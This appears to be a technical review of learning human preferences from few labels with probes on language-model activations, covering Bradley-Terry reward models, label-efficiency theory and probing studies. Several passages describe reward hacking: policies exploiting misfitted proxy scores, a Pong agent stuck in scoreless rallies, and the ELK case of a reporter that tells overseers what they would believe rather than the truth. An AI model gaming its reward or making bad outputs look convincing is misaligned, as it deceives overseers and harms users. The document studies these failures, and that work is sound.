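# Learning human preferences from few labels using a trained model's internal representations

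## Background: from human comparisons to a score read off a model's activations

In work on language models, preference learning means predicting which of two responses a person would choose. Developers want models to be helpful and considerate, but nobody has managed to write those qualities down as a formula. So developers pay people to compare responses, fit a predictor to their choices, and train the model to produce responses that the predictor scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and collecting the human judgments is the expensive part.

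A language model has processed an enormous amount of text before anyone collects judgments about it, and much of that text was written by people praising, correcting and complaining. Its internal state may therefore already separate good answers from bad ones. If so, a very small predictor attached to that internal state might need only a few hundred comparisons, whereas ordinary preference datasets contain several thousand to several hundred thousand.

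### From choices to scores

Comparisons are useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor perform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes problems with the alternatives. Hand-written reward functions tend to have loopholes, which a system finds during training. Demonstrations require someone who is good at the task, and a system that copies them struggles to outperform the demonstrator. The survey traces the use of comparisons in reinforcement learning to two groups working independently in 2011.

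*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. The policy (the model being trained) played Atari games or moved a simulated robot. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers kept refitting a second network, the reward predictor, to all the choices so far, while the policy trained on its score. With 700 comparisons per task, they nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. On Atari, they used 5,500 comparisons per game, with mixed results. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

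Labels were cheap in that setting. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and the researchers put the cost of 5,000 answers at about $36, compared with $25 for computing. A qualified reader needs longer to judge two long answers about tax law, so the label budget, meaning the number of human-labelled examples a method may use, is a tighter constraint for language models. But Christiano and colleagues had no pretrained model to build on, so everything their predictor encoded about backflips came from those 900 choices.

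For language models the basic unit of data is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the one a person preferred. To get from such pairs to a score, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A gap of 1 means that people choose A about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points likewise gives a probability of winning. (A gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.)

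*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the usual training loss from this formula. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the predictor scores the response the person chose one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total loss.

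The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt also leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A response about wine stains with a score of 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem with a score of 2, because they answer different prompts. The formula also puts responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences. It does not distinguish between one person who wavers and a population in which 27% firmly disagree, since both can produce a predicted 73%. It also does not account for accidental wrong choices. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the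 difference in scores.

### Where the activations are

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to that vector, drawing on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention and on further processing of the token's own vector. The resulting vectors, one for each token after each layer, are the activations, also known as hidden states or internal representations. The length of each vector is the model's width, which is commonly 4,096 in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

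Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole prompt and response. Scores are usually read from that vector. The standard reward model, as Lambert describes it, takes it from the final layer. A probe can read any layer, and the final one need not be the best, perhaps because it has to support next-word prediction. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, fitted a separate preference probe at every layer of several small models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, accuracy peaked at layer 11.

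### Three ways to get a score, on one pair

For example, a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it with cold water. Response B recommends boiling water and a stiff brush. A person comparing the two picks A.

The method that takes the least compute is a linear probe. We run the prompt with response A through the model and store the last token's activation at some layer, h(A), then do the same with B. The score is a weighted sum, r = w · h + b, where w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding weights that score the preferred response (here A) above the other in as many labelled pairs as possible, while the language model stays frozen. The probe has 4,097 trainable numbers, but b cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so only the 4,096 weights affect a comparison. These weights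 define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe works only if better responses tend to lie further along it.

Even with only 4,096 weights, many choices of w will usually fit 300 labeled pairs perfectly, so the result depends on how the fitting procedure chooses among them, typically by penalizing large weights. Error bounds for fixed features limit how large the error of such a fit can be.

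A model's activations may also not contain a direction that predicts preferences well. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tests probes on a frozen model using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. The linear probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which withdraws the 95.2% and 84.5% reported earlier. Sinha and colleagues obtained 84.4% with a linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but they used a different model and took their labels from UltraFeedback, where an AI system judged the replies, probably more consistently than a large group of people would. Sinha and colleagues also used 10,000 pairs per probe, so their result indicates what the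 activations contain but not how few labels would be enough to find it.

A reward model in the ordinary sense starts from the same linear layer, here called the reward head. The difference is that training does not stop at the head. The error signal passes down into the language model and changes its weights, so h(A) and h(B) themselves move. If the original activations barely distinguish advice that ruins wool from advice that saves it, fine-tuning can build the distinction, whereas a probe has to make do with what is there. (Freeze everything below the head and the reward model becomes a linear probe on the last layer.)

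The drawback of fine-tuning is that it trains so many numbers. Full fine-tuning of a model of this size adjusts seven or eight billion. LoRA, a popular alternative, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. In the configuration that Sinha and colleagues used for their own fine-tuning, a model with 32 layers and width 4,096 would have at most about 17 million trainable numbers, still some four thousand times as many as the probe. Having so many makes it easier to fit accidental patterns in the labelled set. For example, if preferred responses happen to be longer, a flexible model can use length to predict the label. Length is then a surface confound, meaning a superficial property that predicts the label. Lambert notes that practitioners usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

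The remaining approach tries to avoid preference labels by looking for latent knowledge, which is information that a model represents internally whether or not it appears in its output. For the wine stain, one would ask the model whether response A is better than response B, then complete the question once with "yes" and once with "no" to form a contrast pair. The difference between the two activations isolates the answer, because the rest of the text is the same. A consistency search then looks across many unlabelled contrast pairs for a direction along which the two answers behave like a statement and its negation. This direction may not track human preference, since many other properties also come in opposites. Even if it does, someone still has to check which end means "better".

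Another approach keeps the linear head but generates the labels automatically. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) applies this to vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Each training pair consists of a web caption and a deliberately altered version of it, or an image and a re-rendering from an altered prompt, so the label follows from how the pair was made. A head of a few thousand parameters on a frozen 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark of multimodal preferences and matched it on two others, with about a thousandth of the compute that full fine-tuning would need. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is no longer a demanding baseline, but the savings in labels and compute are still impressive. However, the choice of pairs now determines which reward the head learns, so the reward will miss preferences that altering a caption can't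 express.

### What people do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights never change, but a larger n still makes it more likely that the chosen response is one the reward model overrates.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model being trained, called the policy, to make high-scoring responses more probable. The standard objective is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before this training. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few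 high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the optimal policy for the KL-penalised problem determines the reward. The reward r equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so one can train the policy directly on preference pairs with the ordinary loss. This training raises the probability of A and lowers that of B relative to the reference.

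### Whose activations

"The model's representation of preferences" can refer to quite different things, and claims about saving labels depend on which one is meant.

A plain pretrained model learned whatever separates good answers from bad ones by predicting text. If a probe on such a model works with 300 preference labels, then 300 is the total number of preference labels used. Most chat models that the public can download, however, have already been through preference training. A probe on one of those may also need only 300 new labels, but it relies on the many labels the developer used earlier. Such a result is still useful to someone with a new preference to teach, but it is weaker evidence that models learn human values from pretraining alone. The 84.4% that Sinha and colleagues report is a result of this kind, because their baseline is an instruction-tuned checkpoint that Meta had already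 trained on preferences.

The activations of the policy under training shift with every update. Starting from that same Llama model, Sinha and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell to 80.3% after DPO and stood at 84.7% after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They fitted a new probe to each model, so these figures measure how much preference information remained readable. A probe carried over from before training could do worse. One way to avoid this is to score the policy's text with a frozen copy of the original model, so that only the text changes. If the probe is instead applied to the live policy and gradients flow through the probe, training can raise the score by altering the activations without improving the text.

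### Borrowing public votes to save labels

The idea of preparing a model to need fewer preference labels predates the current interest in probes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human preferences. It used judgments that people had already made for other reasons: 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism.

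Askell and colleagues got better transfer when they converted each ranking into separate good and bad verdicts on the two texts. This beat pretraining on the rankings themselves by about 5% at 500 labelled pairs and 2% at 5,000. They think this is because a model that learns a detailed ranking from one source has to unlearn it on the next. They also had to keep training the model to imitate the better text in each pair. Without that, the extra pretraining stage helped when there were very few labels but hurt when there were more, they suspect because the model picked up trivial features such as length.

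With both in place, the extra stage improved accuracy at 500 labelled pairs for models above roughly a billion parameters and had no effect on smaller ones. At 5,000 pairs the large models still gained, but less. The tests covered summaries that people had ranked, a commonsense completion task and five sets of moral judgments, so only part of the evidence concerns preferences between model responses. Askell and colleagues fine-tuned whole models. They needed fewer labels because the extra stage changed the activations before training on those labels began, whereas a probe relies on activations that are already suitable.

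*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on preference datasets of three sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model had the following accuracies with and without the extra stage.

| Preference pairs for fine-tuning | Reasoning questions: without → with | Choices by chatbot users: without → with |
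|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | 88.0% → 96.4% | 63.3% → 64.9% |
| about 100,000 | 92.4% → 95.4% | 63.2% → 63.9% |
| about 800,000 | 95.9% → 96.8% | 66.2% → 66.8% |

The extra stage replaced a great many labels on reasoning, where answers are right or wrong, but it raised accuracy on user preferences by only a point or two. The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so the rows do not cleanly show how accuracy changes with the number of labels. However, the clear contrast between the columns suggests that a model can pick up a good deal about correctness from public sources and still have most of what users prefer left to learn.

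Wang and colleagues also found that a surface feature, answer length, confounded their model's predictions. Early in training, the predictions matched the voters' choices 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer and 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The gap narrowed only with much more data, which someone with 300 labels does not have.

### When the labels stand still and the policy moves

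Having many labels does not guarantee a good reward predictor, as Christiano and colleagues found with the video game Pong. In one variant of their experiment, they generated all 5,500 labels from the game's score at the start of training and added none later. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips did not represent, and the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, in rallies that repeated the same sequence indefinitely.

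In this case the learned score is the proxy reward, and the game's points are the gold reward it is meant to stand for. Overoptimisation means pushing the proxy up until the gold reward levels off or falls. A small readout on a language model could be more exposed to this than the Pong predictor was, because a score fitted to a few hundred labels depends a lot on chance. It could also be less exposed, because the model that produces the frozen activations was trained on a far wider range of material than any set of labels covers. Both arguments seem reasonable, and experiments are needed to decide between them.

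How much accuracy does a score read off a model's activations lose with fewer labels, and does a fine-tuned reward model lose more? What happens to the score under distribution shift, when the data no longer resemble the labelled pairs or when a policy optimises against it?

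## What theory says about few labels on fixed features

The most exact theoretical results on how many labels are needed cover a simple case, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A linear probe on a frozen model fits this case if people's preferences follow a direction in the model's activations. The features are then the entries of the activation vector, and the labels are used only to estimate the weights.

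Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this case. They assume that people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with some true weights w*, and they work out how far the fitted weights ŵ can be from w* after n comparisons. (They note that OpenAI's InstructGPT could also train the layers below the reward head, and that they hold the features fixed to keep the analysis simple.)

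### What the error bound covers

With probability at least 1 − δ, they prove,

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

d is the number of features, C is a constant, and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. B caps the length of the weight vector, and λ is a small number that keeps the formula usable when the labelled pairs don't cover every direction. γ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest score the problem allows. It is 0.25 when scores stay near zero and 0.045 when they reach 3, because it is hard to tell how far apart two scores are when nearly everyone makes the same choice. Apart from these constants, the error scales as √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels.

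The double bars in ‖ŵ − w*‖ stand for a distance weighted by the data. Apart from a small term in λ, this distance is the root-mean-square error that the error in the weights causes in the predicted score gap between two responses, taken over the labelled pairs. The bound therefore limits the typical error in predicted gaps on pairs like the labelled ones. If the two responses' features never differ along some direction in the labelled pairs, the data place no limit on the weight error in that direction, and more labels of the same kind don't help.

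Even on familiar pairs, the bound looks discouraging when labels are few. With 4,096 features and 300 labels, √(d/n) is 3.7 score points before any constants, which is enough to reverse a near-unanimous preference. Zhu and colleagues also show that, once there are enough labels relative to d, no method can beat the √(d/n) rate on every problem of this kind, so the rate is not just the result of a loose proof.

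A probe that succeeds with 300 labels must therefore be benefiting from some further structure, probably that activations vary mostly along a few directions. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. If only 20 directions mattered, √(20/300) would be 0.26, which is accurate enough to be useful. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. In standard results for penalised fits, an effective dimension replaces d, and each direction with variance s counts as s/(s + λ) of a feature, where λ is the strength of the penalty. If 20 directions have variance 1, the other 4,076 have variance 0.0001, and λ is 0.05, the effective dimension is about 27. However, the penalty also pulls the weights on all those minor directions towards zero, so the probe ignores anything people care about there.

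### Two features and 400 labels

Suppose a response has just two features, the specificity of its advice and the amount of praise it gives the user. Each unit of specificity adds 0.5 to the response's true score, and each unit of praise subtracts 0.2. Annotators compare 400 pairs of responses. The two features vary independently, and the responses in a pair typically differ by one unit of specificity but only a tenth of a unit of praise.

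When choices are close to even, the standard error of a fitted weight is about 2/√(n × variance), where n is the number of labeled pairs and the variance is that of the difference in the feature between the two responses in a pair.

| | Specificity | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Variance of the difference within pairs | 1 | 0.01 |
| Standard error with 400 labels | 0.1 | 1.0 |
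| Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 | 400 | 40,000 |

With a standard error of 1.0, the fitted weight on praise has the wrong sign about 42% of the time. A moderately unlucky fit, one standard error too high, gives a weight of +0.8 instead of the true −0.2. The labelled pairs typically differ by only 0.1 units of praise, so this error changes the predicted gap by 0.1 and the predicted probability of a choice by at most 2.5 percentage points. A test on fresh pairs from the same source would find little wrong. But if a policy learns to add 10 units of praise, the proxy reward goes up by 8 while the true reward goes down by 2.

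The annotators could have prevented this without labeling more pairs. If their 400 pairs had typically differed by a full unit of praise as well, the standard error on praise would also have been 0.1. Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing pairs this way, by asking people to compare those whose feature differences are least well covered by earlier comparisons. With a frozen model, finding such pairs requires only activations, so it uses no labels.

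### Optimising the fitted score

Collecting more labels does not always fix the problem. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which always choosing the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, for every number of labels n above 1. A large n can fail to help if, for example, the sampling scheme includes a poor response in only one comparison, however many comparisons people make in total. If that response wins by luck, no other label corrects its fitted score.

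Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which means subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score before optimising. In the praise example, a margin of one standard error turns the apparent gain of 0.8 per unit of praise into a loss of 0.2, while specificity still gains 0.4. In the four-response example, the pessimistic choice has a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√n. The guarantee weakens if the best responses lie in directions that the labelled pairs barely cover, because pessimism then steers the policy away from those responses too. Zhu and colleagues say their exact algorithm may not be practical when the reward is a whole neural network. For a probe on frozen features, though, computing the margin mainly requires inverting one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which seems to be an advantage over fine-tuned reward models apart from accuracy.

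Zhu and colleagues also see their analysis as justifying the usual KL penalty. The two-feature example shows when the penalty works. If the features follow a bell curve in the reference model's responses, optimising the fitted score under a penalty of strength β moves each feature's average by the feature's variance times its fitted weight, divided by β. If the labelled pairs came from the reference model itself, praise varies little in its responses, so the policy hardly moves in that direction and the loss from praise is under 1% of the gain from specificity.

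Now suppose the labels came from a public dataset with little flattery in it, while the reference model's own responses vary as much in praise as in specificity. The same fitted weights then predict about ten times the improvement that the policy achieves. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which helps only to the extent that the labels cover the kinds of responses the reference model writes.

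Matching the source of the labels to the policy is still not enough if the errors are rare and large. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that optimising under a KL penalty amounts to exponential tilting. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. Suppose the reference model produces a harmful kind of response once in 1,000 times, with a true reward of −5, but the probe scores it +5. Every other response has a true reward of 0, and the probe scores it correctly. The average error is then only 0.01, and a test set of 300 pairs would more likely than not contain no harmful responses. But with β at 0.5, tilting multiplies the probability of harmful responses by about 22,000 before rescaling, so the policy produces them 96% of the time. Its average true reward falls from about 0 to −4.8.

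So a low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret, which is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best available policy's. The guarantee also depends on how far the policy moves from that data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound that multiplies the reward model's training error by an amplification factor, which grows with this movement. One natural measure of the movement is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data, taken as a root-mean-square over the training data. In the example this is about 30. The probe's root-mean-square error on the training data is 0.32, so the product is 9.6, which is also the average error on what the optimised policy writes. A stronger penalty shrinks the factor. With β at 2, only 1.2% of responses are of the harmful kind,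 but the policy also gains much less from whatever the probe gets right.

Another option is to refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that weights fitted to the starting policy's responses would be wrong for a later policy even with unlimited labels. The paper's correction periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to labelled responses that the current policy is likely to produce. It improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' idealised setting, the correction would be unnecessary, because one set of weights is right for all responses and the fit converges to it wherever the labels have coverage. The improvement in practice suggests that real reward models have no such set of weights. However, reweighting reduces the effective number of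 labels, which is a problem when there are few to begin with. If only 10 of 300 labelled pairs resemble the current policy's responses, the new fit depends mostly on those 10.

### Labels that only have to point

The analysis above treats the labels as the source of information about what people value. A more optimistic argument is that the model has already learned human values, so the labels only need to identify where the model represents them.

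In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth puts the chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple embedding of human values at about 70%. He argues that a detailed enough physical simulation of people would contain everything about their values, but nobody could point to the values in it. In neural networks, by contrast, concepts such as "tree" often correspond to a single neuron or a simple direction. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest, such as the position of each molecule. A system with limited memory that has to predict the world will tend to use such summaries. On this view, human values are part of the natural summary of a human, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree.

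Pointing to a concept the model already represents can take far fewer labels than estimating thousands of weights. Suppose a model represents a million concepts, one of which is the standard people apply, and the others agree with people's choices only by chance. If people applied their standard perfectly, each comparison would eliminate about half of the remaining concepts, and 20 comparisons would be enough to identify the right one. If their choices matched the standard only 75% of the time, each comparison would provide about 0.19 bits of information, and the minimum would rise to about 106 comparisons. This is much more promising than the general bound, which gives a 3.7-point error. However, the calculation assumes that wrong concepts disagree with people's choices about half the time, and some probably agree much more often.

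Wentworth discusses the most troublesome of these, the process that produced the labels. People's recorded choices reflect their values, but also their haste, their ignorance and the instructions given to annotators. With enough clean data, a learner scores best by modelling the whole process, errors included. The hope is that the data are good enough to point to values but too noisy for the learner to model the process in detail, though Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. If it is possible, having few labels could help prevent the learner from modelling the process, as well as reducing the labelling work. Wentworth gives this step a 10–20% chance of working, assuming that the simple embedding exists, and the whole path about 10%. These are personal estimates from 2020, before there was much evidence from language models, but Wentworth is much more confident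 that the embedding exists than that the labels can point to it.

Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, expresses a similar idea in equations. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges pairs of responses by written principles, called a constitution, and then trains on its judgments. This often improves the model even though it adds no new information. Under Young's latent value hypothesis, pretraining encodes human values as directions in the activations, but ordinary text generation makes little use of them because most training text has nothing to do with values. Prompting the model to choose the less harmful response makes it use the relevant direction.

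Young illustrates this in two dimensions. True safety lies along (1, 0). The model's default writing follows (0.1, 0.995), so it barely depends on safety, and the constitution activates (0.95, 0.31). Training on the resulting judgments adds the constitution's direction to the default one. When the sum is rescaled to length 1, its component along safety is 0.63, up from 0.1. A bad constitution that activates (−0.8, 0.6) would instead lower that component to −0.40, making the model prefer unsafe responses. Young suggests that even principles as innocent as "not being preachy" might have this effect.

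Young defines the encoding quality ρ as the correlation between true safety and the best linear readout of the activations. The model also implies that even the ideal direction achieves only a fraction ρ of the possible gain when used to pick the better of two responses. Young concludes that the quality of the representation, not the amount of preference data, limits RLAIF. This makes sense for AI judgments, which cost almost nothing, but someone with 300 human labels is limited by both ρ and sampling error.

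Young reports no new experiments but cites earlier findings that fit the hypothesis. For example, RLAIF gave worse results when smaller models did the judging. This could be because larger models encode values better, or simply because they are better at reading long responses.

Young's model assumes that whatever part of safety the activations fail to capture is random noise, independent of the activations. Under this assumption, pushing a policy along the ideal direction never does harm, because what the readout misses averages out to zero. In the example of the harmful responses, the probe's error averaged out to almost nothing over ordinary text, but it was concentrated in one kind of response, and the policy came to produce that kind. Young acknowledges that the analysis leaves out reward hacking. It therefore supports the claim that few labels might be enough to find a good direction,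 but does not show that the direction is safe to optimise.

### What is true and what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raise the best-known objection to the pointing argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a vault whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, even though the tampering never appears on screen.

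The obvious approach is to train a readout, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the training answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure. This training could produce two kinds of reporter. The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the right answer in every simple case, so they have the same training loss. They give different answers only when the footage would fool people, which is when the answer matters most. If people make any mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

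The same ambiguity affects preference labels. Suppose a response recommends chlorine bleach for the wine-stained jumper and describes it as gentle on wool. Bleach dissolves wool, but an annotator who doesn't know this may well choose the response. Let one feature stand for whether the advice works and another for whether an annotator would think it works. If the annotators understand every question in the labelled set, the two responses in each pair differ by the same amount on both features. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights, and the fit is perfect even if all the weight is on what annotators would think. A penalty on large weights would split the weight equally if the features have the same scale, and a policy could then earn half of the reward for good advice by making bad advice convincing. If the annotators misjudge some pairs, the feature for what they would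 think fits the labels better than the feature for what works, and more labels of the same quality only strengthen the evidence for the wrong feature.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they consider it plausible at first sight that an honest one would generalise. A linear probe on fixed features also has fewer ways to go wrong than a fine-tuned reporter, since it can't build a human simulator and can only pick one up if the model already represents human belief along some direction. Unfortunately, a model trained to predict what people write is likely to represent what they believe, because doing so helps it predict. Testing which direction a probe picks up in practice requires experiments where the researchers know the truth and representing something else would help the model's predictions.

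The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to one type of proposal for ruling out the human simulator. The human simulator uses only what a person could observe, so proposals of this type favour reporters whose answers also vary with the rest of the predictor's internal state. A reporter can meet this criterion by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers then carry no more information about the diamond than the human simulator's do.

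Another reply is to model the annotator's beliefs explicitly. Suppose we knew that the annotator thought the bleach was safe for wool. The choice would then be evidence that the annotator values advice that spares the wool. A reward fitted to the features as the annotator believed them to be would give sparing the wool a positive weight, and the same weight applied to the true features would count against bleach. If the beliefs are known and vary in enough directions, the choices determine the weights up to sampling error.

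The difficult part is getting the annotator's beliefs, because nobody can write down what an annotator believes about every response. The suggestion is to take these beliefs from the representations of a foundation model (a large pretrained model), which may encode both how things are and how they would look to a person. This is a hypothesis, which the mathematics does not establish. The original difficulty also returns, because someone has to work out which direction in the representations stands for the facts and which for the annotator's view of them.

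### Missing, curved and moving features

A real model can lack the feature a preference depends on, which breaks the assumption of fixed linear features. Young expects this for new ethical dilemmas, norms specific to a culture and values that changed after pretraining. A probe on a frozen model cannot recover such a preference, however many labels it is trained on. The features that are present also differ in strength between models, and when several sets of weights fit the labels, a penalty on large weights favours the strongest features. This may be one reason why reward models take on some of the values of the model they started from, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found in ten open models.

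A preference can also be present in the features but nonlinear. People like some formality and some detail, but dislike too much of either. Young shows that no single direction is always better for such a quality, because the direction of improvement depends on whether the model's current responses fall below or above the ideal. A probe fitted to responses that are all too casual would correctly learn that more formality is better, but a policy trained on it would become too formal. One remedy is to add squares and products of the activations as extra features, so that the score can rise and then fall. For 4,096 activations, this adds about 8.4 million features, which removes the advantage of having few weights to estimate unless something else narrows the set of features.

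The bound for fixed features no longer applies once fine-tuning changes the features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* points out that analyses of small networks often fix the first layer before fitting the readout, and that they give guarantees about prediction error rather than about the policy a reward model leads to, which is what matters. The paper instead analyses reward models that learn their features, in a simplified setting where the reward depends on one unknown direction in the input. A probe keeps its features fixed only if it scores with a frozen copy of the model. If it reads the live policy's activations, the direction identified from the labels at the start may come to represent something else.

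## Inspections of trained models: what they already represent about preferences

A few labels can identify a preference only if the model represents it, which researchers can check by examining existing models. These studies can show that information is decodable, meaning that a separate predictor (a probe) can recover it from the activations, or that the model uses the information, meaning that changing it changes the model's output. For example, a probe could probably decode whether a response contains a semicolon, even if nothing the model writes afterwards depends on it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations while the model runs. They add a multiple of a direction (steering), set some entries to zero (ablation), or remove the component along a direction (projection).

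Information about preferences may be decodable many layers before it affects the output. Sinha and colleagues' preference probes were most accurate at layer 11 of 28. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, instead tracks how a reward model's own score develops from layer to layer. In a Skywork reward model with 32 layers, the score gap between two responses first reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. These are different models, but one possible explanation is that the middle layers hold the information in directions that the reward head doesn't use.

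### Decoding separate qualities

A person's choice between two responses mixes several judgments, such as whether each response is correct, harmless and clear. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six such qualities separately in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze each reward model and fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to the last token's final-layer activation, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses per quality. With two classes for each quality, the probes averaged 79.6% on a reward model called GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B and 75.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model it started from. Most of what the probes could decode was therefore present before the reward training, though Meta had already trained the chat model on preferences.

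These averages probably overstate how well the probes work. Five reward models with different base models all score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that a probe can reach this score by always predicting the more common class. If so, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score of 89.1% is worse than a probe would get by ignoring the response. The harmlessness results are more convincing, with accuracy of 80.4% for the chat model and 90.9% for the reward model, while two other reward models reach only 54.5%.

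Huo and colleagues also trained policies against ten reward models and found that those with more accurate probes produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8 for every quality. But the reward models had different amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and more data could improve the probes and the policies separately, so the correlations don't show that the scores depend on what the probes read.

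In a further experiment, they computed the typical activation for each class of each quality. During reinforcement learning, they then discarded any response whose activation was far from all of these typical activations. The resulting policy's responses beat the starting model's 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from a single training run, but the results suggest that activations can indicate when a reward score is unreliable.

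### A reward model with named heads

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model designed to compute its score from separate qualities. It has 19 linear heads on a frozen reward model, each fitted by ordinary regression to ratings of one quality, such as honesty, verbosity or the readability of code. A small network computes a weight for each head from the prompt, and the final score is the weighted sum. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, compared with 83.6 for the underlying reward model. It needed a lot of data, about 585,000 rated examples for the heads and a million preference pairs for the weights.

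Wang and colleagues found that most of the heads gave higher scores to more verbose responses. They corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

The final score uses all of these heads, but a head's name may not describe what it measures. An informal audit in a forum post tried to check the names, but four of the names it used (engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness) are not in Wang and colleagues' list, so it may have matched some scores to the wrong qualities. Its results for verbosity and helpfulness are easier to interpret because both are on the list.

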